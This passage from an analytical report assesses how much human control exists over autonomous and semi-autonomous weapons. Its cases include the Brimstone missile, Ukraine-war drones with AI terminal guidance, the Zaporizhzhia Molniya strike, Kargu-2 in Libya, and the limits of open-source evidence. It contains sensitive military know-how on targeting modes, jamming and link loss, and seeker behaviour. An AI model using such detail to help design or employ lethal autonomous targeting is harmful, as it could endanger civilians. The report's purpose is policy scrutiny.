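- In a column attack, the crew fires three or six missiles, and each one takes a different vehicle in the line according to the order of release.
- In an area attack, the crew fires between three and twelve, and each missile works out its own search area from the target position and its place in the sequence.

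In both modes, people choose a rule for sharing out the targets, and nobody assigns a missile to a particular vehicle. The ministry didn't say which mode the crews used. Mulholland's briefing gives a limit of six missiles for a column attack, so a salvo of 12 suggests an area attack, unless the software had changed by 2011 or the crew combined two column attacks. If it was an area attack, the missiles searched several patches of ground around the reported position, and P covered more than the spot where NATO had seen the vehicles.

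The defence of the salvo is still good. NATO had found a particular body of armoured vehicles, crews flew out to attack it, and a profile limited to armour would have spared most civilian traffic. CSIS lists no reported collateral damage. If the vehicles were where NATO had seen them and no other armour was nearby, P lay within G, and people selected the target in the sense that matters. On the Geneva chair's reading, the missiles would then not count as autonomous weapons in this attack, although the same missiles fired at "any armour around Sebha" would.

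Those conditions can't be checked, because the ministry published neither the size of the search areas nor the time between the last sighting and the launch. Its figures of 24 missiles and eight fires also leave 16 missiles unaccounted for, or 14 if the crews fired 22. Some may have hit vehicles that were already burning, others may have disabled vehicles without setting them alight, and the rest may have missed or destroyed themselves. None of these outcomes would harm bystanders. But without knowing where about two thirds of the missiles went, a commander can't show that all of them kept to the group.

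So the salvo probably passes the target choice test but clearly fails the supervision test. The laser-guided attacks in the same campaign are easier to defend. Think Defence reports that in July 2011 a single Dual Mode Brimstone destroyed a tank in an alleyway without damaging the surrounding buildings. A person had chosen that tank and could have explained the choice.

### Ukraine

Britain has also given Brimstone to Ukraine. Reports of its use there began in May 2022, and footage soon showed crews launching it from a truck. According to Think Defence, a ministerial answer in July 2022 confirmed deliveries of Brimstone and its maritime version, and Brimstone 2 followed later that year.

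None of this establishes which guidance mode the Ukrainian crews used, and the judgment about human control depends on the mode. If a ground crew can't see a target several kilometres away, it needs either a soldier or drone close enough to mark the vehicle with a laser, or a radar search of an area that somebody has reported. Laser marking would give a person control until impact. A radar search would resemble the Sebha salvo, but in a harder setting, because Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks, some of them the same models, and a radar signature can't reliably separate the two sides. Crews would depend on the start-search distance and the search box to protect their own side's tanks, and how well those settings worked would depend on how accurately the crews knew where those tanks were.

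### Brimstone 3

The newest version, Brimstone 3, has a combined radar and laser seeker. Molinelli (2025), in *Next steps for BRIMSTONE 3, SPEAR 3 and SEA VENOM*, writes that its software includes all the engagement modes developed for earlier versions. If so, the missile can still search an area by itself.

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. In April 2025 the defence minister Maria Eagle told Parliament that she expected the missile to be on Protector, the RAF's new remotely piloted aircraft, by the end of that year and on the Typhoon fighter by the end of 2026 (Eagle, 2025, *Guided Weapons*). Luke Pollard, who answered later questions, reported in September 2026 that the last trials of safe release from the aircraft had ended in June, with more testing in August. *Brimstone 3 cleared for use on Protector drone* (Allison, 2026) quotes his answer of 19 October that operational clearances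 for Protector were in place. *MBDA retrasa al año 2027 la integración del nuevo misil Brimstone 3* (Libertad Digital, 2026) quotes a later answer in which he said that integration on Typhoon had been delayed until 2027 because operational priorities had moved to Protector.

Protector could improve Brimstone's result on knowledge of the setting, since a crew can watch a road for hours before firing, but it doesn't change what happens after a radar-guided launch. In the October answer, Pollard referred to "the use of Brimstone 3" without saying whether the clearances cover every mode or only those in which a person marks the target.

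## How do Ukraine-war drones with automatic terminal guidance measure up?

A Brimstone crew makes its last decision before launch. The pilot of a small attack drone can decide much later, with the target already on a screen, and leave only the last stretch of the flight to software. Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by video from a camera in the nose. Both armies in the Ukraine war have put small computers on some of their drones to process the video on board, and news reports tend to call all of the results "AI drones". That name covers three functions, which leave very different amounts of work to a person:

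- **Target lock.** The pilot marks an object, and the drone follows it to impact even if the link fails.
- **Target suggestion.** Software finds objects in the video and outlines them, and an operator decides which to attack.
- **Target search.** People send the drone to a site or an area, and software picks what to strike there.

One drone may offer more than one of these, so its name alone doesn't show which function somebody used.

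### Target lock

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Drone makers told her that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on live video, confirms it by eye and switches on the target lock. The software then steers the drone into the selected point. While the link lasts, the pilot can adjust the drone's course slightly, for example towards thinner armour. A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law works in much the same way. The pilot flips a switch, a red square closes around a target such as a truck, and one algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone.

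In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. Later reports describe such guidance as common but don't give a count. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls it "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have it, according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

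There is less evidence about named Russian systems. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that both armies are experimenting with AI in several drone models but have used machine vision on a large scale only for terminal guidance. Bode and Watts found references to AI for just two of the 24 loitering munitions they studied, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. The Kargu-2's alleged autonomous attack in Libya is disputed. A reference to AI also doesn't establish which function the software performs.

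The best-known success rates also come from CSIS. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but those ranges imply anything from a 3.5-fold (20 to 70) to an eightfold (10 to 80) increase. Highly skilled pilots told CSIS that they hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without autonomous guidance, so their hit rate would rise by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7.

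Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his product had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent. He called the results preliminary, and he sells the product. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly. Nobody appears to have published an independent trial. A hit rate also measures only how often drones reached the marked object, not how often pilots had marked the wrong one.

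### The seconds after the lock

According to CSIS, the distance at which these drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. CSIS gives no speed for the drones. It does say that VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h, and a drone that chases such a target from behind has to fly faster than that. Assuming 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, the times from lock to impact on a stationary target are:

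300 m ÷ 25 m/s = 12 seconds

1,000 m ÷ 25 m/s = 40 seconds

2,000 m ÷ 25 m/s = 80 seconds

The pilot can use this time only while the link holds. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a range of 200 to 300 metres. If a pilot locks on from 1 km to a vehicle with a 300-metre jammer beside it, the link holds for the first 700 metres, or 28 seconds, and is lost for the last 12. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds, so the last chance to intervene comes slightly earlier. A pilot who locks on at 300 metres loses the link at the same moment and has no time to reconsider. A long-range jammer can break the link much further from the target.

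Drones can also lose their link without being jammed. According to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian account of the Zhluktenko interview, steep dives and sharp manoeuvres can break the Starlink satellite connection of Hornet, a mid-range attack drone. Hills and buildings block ordinary radio signals as a drone descends. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, when the picture would be most useful.

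Before drones had target lock, losing the link usually ended the attack because nobody was steering any more. Jamming therefore served as a crude way to abort an attack, although defenders weren't using it to protect bystanders. With a lock, a jammed drone continues its attack, and the operator, the only person who could have called it off, no longer can. A designer could make the drone disarm itself whenever the link fails, but jamming would then defeat it again, which is the problem developers wrote the software to solve.

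A drone that searches an area without a link is much further from any human decision. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes. He told the BBC that Ukraine can launch Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles (160 km) away, where AI directs them onto targets as they find them. If such a drone flew without a link at the speed assumed above, the journey alone would take:

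160 km ÷ 90 km/h ≈ 1.8 hours

At twice that speed it would take 53 minutes, plus the time spent searching. A person walking at 5 km/h covers about 56 metres in the 40 seconds after a lock and 4.4 km in 53 minutes. The pilot with the lock needs to know who could walk into a small patch of ground already on the screen. The people who launch the searching drone can't know who will be in the area an hour later, and they haven't chosen the object it will hit.

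### Target suggestion

ZIR, a Ukrainian kit, adds automatic detection to a drone. CSIS says its software can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defences and armoured vehicles, and can lock on from 1 km away. It can therefore do more than suggest targets, and how much more depends on what the unit using it allows. The same is true of Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade say its AI helps to pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and guide the drone in. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot.

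Target suggestions can also come from headquarters. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reports that Ukraine trains targeting models on battlefield data within Delta, its command-and-control platform. Accounts of Russian drones have focused on target search and mention no system that only suggests targets. It is unclear how widely either army uses suggestions. In early 2025 CSIS found that AI on Ukrainian drones was still limited to basic recognition and tracking, without advice on which target to attack first. Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of how often the suggestions are right.

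Software can improve human control by making good suggestions, such as labelling a vehicle as a civilian car or pointing out a gun under a camouflage net to a tired pilot. The benefit depends on whether the pilot can check them. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, quotes a speaker who is delighted that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the operator may not see it at all. That is a real military advantage, but a pilot who can't make out the object is approving the software's suggestion without being able to check it.

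Küsters and Conradie argue that a formal right to approve or reject a target means little when people over-trust the machine and have no time to think. Their evidence comes mainly from larger targeting systems in Gaza and Iran, so it warns of a risk with small drones but doesn't prove it. The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 had about a minute and still followed the computer, and FPV pilots may soon have less time per target. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine sees autonomy as a way to reduce the number of decisions each operator makes, and perhaps to let one person run several drones. The Murphy–Burke formula, a general staffing rule for robots, would require 11 people for five drones with one payload each.

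### Target search

In June 2025, Ukraine used lorries to smuggle drones close to Russian airbases for an attack it called Operation Spiderweb, which it said hit 41 aircraft. By Ukraine's account, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and their warheads went off automatically when they detected their targets. Their search was much narrower than some others because people had chosen the bases and the kind of object to hit, and few other things on a military airfield resemble a bomber.

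The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a far broader search to New Scientist. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* recounts his claim that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator Mode" in 2024. He said there was no video and no link, and the drones would kill everything they found in the area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that his company has not repeated the trial. The story rests on his word. If it is true, the target profile was close to "anything there", about the worst possible result on choice of target.

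Ukrainian accounts differ on how far such searching has spread. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said the armed forces are testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, with no deaths reported so far. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says AI selects and recognises targets in practically all the long-range strikes on Russian supplies that Ukrainian units show. Yet Zhluktenko says all the systems now in service keep a person significantly involved, especially in choosing the target. He describes Hornet as finishing an attack on a marked target, while Brown describes it as finding targets for itself. Both could be right about different missions, because an operator may or may not use Hornet's satellite link to approve a strike.

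International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* names two Russian models, the V2U and the MS001. Ukrainian military intelligence says the V2U uses an Nvidia minicomputer to fly and select targets by itself. A Ukrainian major general has described the MS001, after air defences intercepted one. The best-documented case involves a third Russian drone, the Molniya, which is cheap and mass-produced.

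### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza reports why Ukrainian investigators think no person guided it at the end. It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so experts could examine its terrain images and code, which they said showed what kinds of target it would recognise and attack.

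The missing antennas prove little by themselves. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone can also follow a preset route without a link. The code is better evidence, but the specialists who read it were Ukrainian, and the two drones the reporters saw came from earlier attacks. Bondar said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI.

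According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software chose an object, probably the propane tanks. The drone then failed to get round a building and did not reach the object.

Russia could use the reasoning that favoured the Brimstone salvo near Sebha to argue that people had selected this target, since they chose the station and the software could only pick some part of it. That argument might change the weapon's class, but it doesn't improve the verdict on human control. A petrol station in a city is normally a civilian object, people come and go there all day, and nobody was watching when the drone arrived. A pilot with live video might have seen the student and turned away, but might also have flown at the tanks anyway, because people had decided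 to attack a petrol station.

### The five tests

The table assumes that target search runs without a working link.

| Test | Target lock | Target suggestion | Target search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Passes if the pilot can recognise the marked object | Depends on whether the pilot checks each suggestion | Depends on the profile: parked bombers are narrow, "infantry" is not |
| Knowledge of the setting | Mostly passes when the pilot locks on, if the video is clear enough | The same, if the pilot looks beyond the outlined object | Fails unless somebody else is observing the area |
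| Limits of time and area | Passes for a still target; a moving one can draw the drone further | The same, once the pilot has approved a target | Ranges from one site to a whole district |
| Ability to supervise and stop | Weak: lasts only as long as the link | Good before approval, then the same as target lock | Fails |
| Predictability and responsibility | Mostly passes: the pilot can account for the choice, though the lock may slip | Harder: a mistake may be the software's, the pilot's or both | Weak: public test results are lacking, and the commander must answer for whatever the drone finds |

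Frequent updates complicate the last test. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their recognition software as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage, so a spring trial may be a poor guide to the version a unit flies in autumn. Operator training can take as little as 30 minutes, which may be enough to learn how to lock on but hardly enough to learn when the lock is likely to fail.

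### Moving vehicles, bystanders and people who surrender

A moving target takes the attack to a place that the pilot may not have looked at. Suppose a truck is driving away at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, when the pilot locks on from 1 km behind. The drone gains only 8.3 metres on it each second:

1,000 m ÷ 8.3 m/s ≈ 120 seconds

In those two minutes the drone flies 3 km, the greatest distance CSIS gives for ZIR's autonomous operation, and the truck covers 2 km, perhaps into a village. If the truck carries a jammer with a 300-metre range, the pilot loses the link for the last 36 seconds, during which the truck travels 600 metres. The pilot who selected the truck has no way of choosing where it blows up.

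The picture may also be poor to begin with, because many FPV drones still use cheap analogue video and some targets are far away. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, citing Reuters, reports that a Ukrainian pilot struck "what appeared to be" a Russian tank about 20 km away and said he could not have reached it without AI guidance. The lock helped the drone reach the target but could not help the pilot confirm that it was a tank.

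Pilots also lock on to people. The Kyiv Independent lists a soldier among the objects a pilot might select, and Azhnyuk's software can hold a lock on soldiers hiding among trees. Bondar told the paper that the software can tell a tank from a human but that distinguishing soldiers from civilians, or Russians from Ukrainians, "has not been solved".

Surrender is harder still for a machine to recognise. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, and on this front that may mean surrendering to a drone. A captured Russian quoted by CSIS said that he saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he gave himself up. If a soldier raises his hands early in the 40 seconds, the pilot may see it and steer away. In the last 12 seconds, the drone keeps following his outline if his own side's jammer has cut off the pilot, the only person who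 could have spared him. If the drone were searching for targets without a link, nobody would see his hands at any point.

### Has anyone judged these drones?

No one appears to have scored Ukraine-war drones with automatic terminal guidance under a published framework. MARA's single score for human control would describe them poorly, because a person chooses the target but nobody can stop the attack if the link fails after the drone has locked on.

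Bode and Watts come closest to a verdict, but their cautious conclusion applies to loitering munitions as a group. They also want states to prohibit machine learning in these weapons' targeting functions, because it may make particular decisions harder to predict and explain. Taken literally, such a ban could cover even a target lock, since The Fourth Law's module uses a neural network to update the outline of a marked truck. The ban seems about right for software that chooses the target but too strict for software that follows an object a person has chosen.

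Other assessments are less formal. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine-learning functions still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. This was a judgement of the technology's capabilities, and the reports from 2026 have made it partly out of date. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) lists the Zaporizhzhia strike as one of the first confirmed cases of lethal force by AI without real-time human oversight. The entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, carries a notice that it isn't the OECD's official view, and adds no new investigation.

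### Does target lock serve the pilot's choice or prepare to replace it?

The military case for target lock is that it hits the target a human chose more reliably than a human pilot can. A pilot steering by delayed video through jamming may choose the right vehicle and still miss it. If each drone hits with probability p, an army needs on average 1/p drones for one hit. At 12 per cent that is about eight drones, and at 75 per cent it is between one and two, which agrees with what CSIS heard from its interviewees. At the lower rate, about seven drones miss for every hit, and they may land with live warheads. In that sense, a weapon that goes where its user intended is easier to control, even if nobody can recall it.

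The opposing argument is that each improvement to the lock also brings target search closer. A simple tracker follows a patch of pixels and loses a truck that drives into shadow, while Azhnyuk's software recognises the truck when it comes out again. Software that can do this has some of what it needs to find a truck that nobody has marked. The Fourth Law describes last-mile guidance as the first of five steps to full autonomy, and is testing automatic targeting as another. Craig S. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, argues that the gap between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is narrower than most policymakers want to admit.

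Jamming also gives both armies a reason to cross that gap. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will displace human decisions about proportionate force and the protection of civilians. However, Andriy Chulyk of Sine Engineering, which makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm isn't pursuing full autonomy, and Azhnyuk said that one-off demonstrations were already feasible but mass deployment was not yet in prospect. The newspaper itself saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones choose their own targets, because they fly over so many civilians. Brown's description of Hornet suggests that this restraint may already be weakening at shorter ranges.

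Both arguments hold, because the first is about a single attack and the second is about where the technology is going. A pilot who has a clear view of a military vehicle in open country, locks on and loses the link for the last 12 seconds has exercised enough control over that attack. That judgment doesn't apply when software on the same airframe picks the vehicle, though the two attacks may look identical from outside. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could tell the difference only because the drone's computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian companies encrypt theirs.

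## How far can open sources and manufacturers' claims be trusted?

Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had a drone's computer and could read its code. Hardly anyone who assesses a weapon has that kind of access. Surveys of weapons in service rely mostly on what companies, defence ministries and journalists have chosen to publish, and the people who compiled them openly acknowledge how little this material can establish.

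Boulanin and Verbruggen took their data from industry guides, company websites, press releases, newspapers, defence publications, reports by non-governmental organisations, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system. This was difficult for many systems because few details were public and some sources might be biased or badly translated, so they colour-coded the information by reliability. Watts and Bode compiled their catalogue of loitering munitions from marketing material, ministries' fact sheets, news reports, social media posts and earlier weapons catalogues.

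Three sources can share one origin, for example if a trade magazine shortens a company's press release and a newspaper quotes the magazine. So counting sources helps only if somebody traces each claim to a person who saw the weapon work.

Open sources have the widest gaps on the question that matters most for human control, whether a weapon can attack by itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen found 130 armed systems with some autonomy in targeting, but could not establish whether 31 of them, nearly a quarter, could attack without a human. Dickow and colleagues admit that they did not know most of the parameters for some of the weapons they scored.

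Watts and Bode write that they have not used the munitions in their catalogue or seen them tested, and that readers should treat the entries as indicative. They printed "No Data Available" where they found nothing. They also warn that people have used the word "autonomy" for different things at different times, so descriptions of one weapon can contradict each other. They don't know the rules of engagement either, and commanders may forbid some functions that the catalogue lists.

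Some countries also publish much less than others. PAX's *Where to Draw the Line* covers mostly Western-made systems and explains that Chinese and Russian ones are harder to investigate from open sources. A survey can therefore make a secretive country look less advanced than it is.

### Selling autonomy, then stressing the operator

A company that wants orders has reason to call its weapon autonomous, because armies want weapons that need fewer trained operators and keep working when the enemy jams the communications link. That description becomes a liability when lawyers, diplomats or reporters ask who decides to kill, so the company then has reason to emphasize the operator's role.

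A manufacturer's brochure and its denial can both be true. A brochure usually describes what the weapon can do in its most advanced mode, whereas a denial often describes how the company expects people to use it. Anyone comparing the two has to check whether they refer to the same function, mode and user.

Armed forces and governments also have something to gain from how weapons are described. An RAF handbook called Brimstone "fully autonomous", while the ministry's doctrine writers avoided the label. Armed forces publish videos of hits and seldom of misses, and a country under attack benefits from showing that its enemy uses machines that kill indiscriminately. A claim deserves more trust when it goes against the speaker's interests. The drone maker Yaroslav Azhnyuk weakened his sales pitch by calling his own product's hit rates preliminary, which is a reason to believe him on that point.

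### Guardium

Guardium is an unmanned ground vehicle that entered service with the Israeli armed forces in 2008. Its maker, G-NIUS, a joint venture of Israel Aerospace Industries and Elbit Systems, advertised it as a "fully-autonomous" vehicle for complex combat missions. A buyer could take this to mean that Guardium chose its own targets.

Dickow and colleagues took it to mean mainly that the vehicle could drive along programmed routes. They assumed that a person operated the vehicle remotely and that it couldn't identify, select or attack targets without direct human control. They gave the vehicle 3 out of 10 for the absence of human control.

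The assumption has a large effect on the result. Guardium scored 70 points out of 170, or 41.2%. The control mark counts double, so a reader who believed the advertisement and gave the vehicle a 10 would get:

70 + 2 × (10 − 3) = 84 points, or 49.4%

That would move Guardium from eighth to fourth place among the eleven cases, above the piloted Eurofighter and one point below the threshold for closer scrutiny. One more point for either navigation or abstract orders would take it over the threshold.

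Guardium's brochure advertises autonomy, whereas Dickow and colleagues assume human control. Their cautious reading is more plausible, since "autonomous" navigation in military systems often means only following preset coordinates. But they had no further details of Guardium's autonomous functions, and no test report or operator's manual, so neither the autonomy nor the human control is established.

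### Kargu-2 in Libya

STM, a Turkish state-owned company, makes Kargu-2, a small loitering munition with rotors. In 2021 news outlets around the world reported that it might have been the first autonomous weapon with machine learning to attack people. Their source was two sentences by United Nations investigators monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. In 2020 the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar.

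The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions had attacked convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

Because of the word "or", the passage would still be true if ordinary armed drones with remote crews had carried out every attack. "Without requiring" a link describes what the munition could do if the link failed, and an operator may have had a working link throughout. The panel gave no date, place or number of attacks. Its next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase follows a reference to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally describes losses of those systems.

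The evidence behind the claim is equally hard to assess, because the sentence about programming has no footnote of its own. A general note to that part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two analyses from research institutes, the panel's own work and social media commentary. The panel also complained that Turkey, like Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, had either not answered its questions about arms supplies or not answered them in detail.

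The panel's task partly explains this. To find a breach of the embargo, it had to establish that a weapon had reached Libya and who had sent it, but it did not need to know which mode anyone had used. It listed Kargu-2 among Turkey's transfers and gave 27 May 2020 as the date it identified that transfer.

The same table lists Harpy, which the panel identified on 6 April 2020 among the equipment transferred to the Tripoli government's side. The entry is evidence of a transfer but not of an attack. Some of what the panel wrote about autonomous weapons may refer to Harpy, because "fire, forget and find" describes it very well and the panel credited autonomous weapons with helping to defeat the Pantsir, which uses radar. However, the panel does not say so, and Harpy could not have hunted lorries or found the Pantsir crews who had switched from radar to cameras.

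### How the story grew

Some commentators preserved the panel's uncertainty. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal commentary from West Point, described a "possible use" of autonomous weapons. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* noted that the panel had not established whether the drone killed anyone or which mode it was in.

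Others presented a possible attack as one that had happened. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by saying that a drone had attacked soldiers, and only then added "if confirmed". UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* said the panel had reported that government forces used Kargu-2 drones against a retreating column, which removes the panel's "or". A commentary in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* dated the offensive to March 2020. The panel gave 27 March as the day the Libyan prime minister announced the operation, but did not date the drone attacks that followed. Editorji's *This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command* reported that a Kargu-2 had attacked one soldier, rather than convoys, in a "highly efficient autonomous mode". All these articles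 depend on the same paragraph, so they are not separate sources for the attack.

### What STM claimed

STM's statements had encouraged the story. Murat İkinci, a former chief executive, said Kargu had a facial recognition system. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed* reported that, according to STM, the drone uses machine learning to classify objects and to "select and engage targets". KPBS (2021) was more careful, reporting that Kargu-2 has autonomous and manual modes but "purports to use" machine learning.

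After the panel's report came out, the emphasis shifted to human control. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported the company's denial. According to the EurAsian Times, Özgür Güleryüz, by then STM's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel at any time before the attack. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order.

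These denials don't settle the matter. Demir was describing Turkey's armed forces, not the Libyan government forces with Turkish advisers that the panel described. Güleryüz's account of the button may be accurate for normal use, but an operator can't cancel an attack after the link has failed. His statement would refute the panel's account only if the software prevents attacks without a fresh command, and STM hasn't published anything that would let an outsider check this.

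The notoriety doesn't seem to have hurt sales. Güleryüz later claimed that at least 20 countries were interested in buying the drone.

Based on the panel's evidence, the Kargu-2 was probably in Libya. Nobody has publicly proved that one attacked anybody there, selected a target without an operator, or killed someone.

### KUB-BLA and Lancet

ZALA Aero, part of Russia's Kalashnikov group, makes KUB-BLA and Lancet. When Kalashnikov presented KUB-BLA in 2019, it said that a user would enter the target's coordinates or pick the target from the camera image, which leaves the choice to a person. ZALA has also advertised software that detects objects and recognises their class and type in real time, and a weapon using it might select targets without a person.

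Photographs from Kyiv in March 2022 showed the wreck of a KUB-BLA. They were good evidence that Russia was using the munition, but they couldn't show whether it carried recognition software, let alone whether anyone had switched the software on. The munition could have flown to fixed coordinates without it.

More evidence is available on Lancet. Ukrainian examiners have found small Nvidia computers in wrecks, and some Russian videos show a frame around a vehicle and a message that the drone has locked on. This evidence makes it reasonable to infer that Lancet can lock onto a target, but it doesn't establish that the drone can search for one. The same computer could run either function, and the videos often begin after someone or something has picked the vehicle. Many clips also come from a second drone that was watching the target, which suggests that people had found it beforehand. Russian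 units choose which attacks to release, so the videos can't show how often the lock fails or settles on the wrong object.

### Which of the five tests can outsiders check?

A weapon's hardware is the easiest to check, because it appears in brochures and survives in wreckage. Software settings are much harder to check, and outsiders hardly ever see the orders and training behind an attack.

| Test | Often possible to check | Rarely possible | Almost never possible |
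|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Type of sensor and warhead | The target profile in the software | What the crew believed it was attacking |
| Knowledge of the setting | What stood near the target, from satellite images and witnesses | How old the user's information was | Which checks the rules of engagement required |
| Limits of time and area | Maximum range and endurance | The search area and time limit for one attack | Any tighter limits in the commander's orders |
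| Ability to supervise and stop | Whether the weapon has a data link | Which mode it was in and whether the link worked | How the crew had trained to use its veto |
| Predictability and responsibility | Some of the failures that killed people or left wreckage | Failure rates in realistic tests | Who approved the attack and what they knew about the weapon's faults |

Published figures for Harpy's range differ by 300 km, even though range is one of the easier facts to check. As the Zaporizhzhia case showed, a missing antenna doesn't establish whether software chose the target.

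Knowing a weapon's hardware can also be enough to show that it fails the supervision test, but not that it passes. Nobody can recall a munition that has no data link, but a link is useful only if it works and someone is paying attention. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that the original Harpy fails the test, but much less confident that a Phalanx crew passes it.

### What would settle a disputed case?

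The best evidence would be a log of the attack that recorded the weapon's mode, the state of the link, the object that the software matched with its target profile and every command from the operator. A munition usually destroys its own computer, but the control station may keep a copy of the log. The United States has published findings from such records at least once, after USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and investigators used the ship's recorded data to check the crew's reports about the airliner. That disclosure followed an international outcry, and no comparable log of a routine attack with Harpy, Brimstone or Kargu-2 appears to be public.

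Test reports would help with predictability if they covered mistakes as well as hits. The RAF's trial result for Brimstone, 21 hits from 22 missiles, became public through a squadron officer's briefing, but it doesn't show how often the missile would attack the wrong object. Suppose all 22 missiles had also flown over a bus and ignored it. If the true error rate is e and the trials are independent, the chance of 22 correct results is (1 − e)<sup>22</sup>, which falls to 5% when e is about 0.13. Even a perfect result would therefore be compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%. By the same standard, a commander who wants to rule out a rate above 1% would need about 300 trials without a mistake.

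States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would be unlawful. These reviews could show which uses government lawyers expected and what restrictions they imposed. But the protocol doesn't oblige states to publish them, and no state appears to have released a full review of any weapon discussed here. Even a published review would cover the weapon's design and expected use, not what happened in a particular attack.

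Ukraine has been the most open about captured weapons. Its experts have described the insides of several Russian drones, and reporters have seen some of the hardware. Because Ukraine is at war with Russia, its findings would be more convincing if a laboratory in a neutral country examined the same drone's computer and reached the same result. Encryption may prevent both the Ukrainian experts and the laboratory from reading what is stored on it.

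Bode and Watts want states to disclose how they operate weapons with automated functions. Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who saw the list of radar signals on a Harpy would know which radars to alter, and one who knew exactly which speeds Phalanx ignores could design a missile to fly at those speeds. But an enemy would gain much less from learning how long operators train, who may authorise automatic mode or how many hours a year a crew uses it. Outsiders have almost no way to learn these things unless states disclose them.

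## Do the assessors agree, and what do their disagreements show?

Better disclosure would settle some arguments about weapons in service, but the assessors would still disagree because few of them have answered the same question. Most published a class, a score or a description of the operator's job. Only some also judged whether people had enough control, and the table below contains only those judgements.

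| Assessor | Harpy | Phalanx or Goalkeeper | Brimstone, searching an area by itself | Ukraine-war drones with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not enough for a long search where civilians may appear | Perhaps enough, if a supervisor can veto (Phalanx) | Not enough, though a borderline case | |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2020 | | Seems enough (Phalanx) | | |
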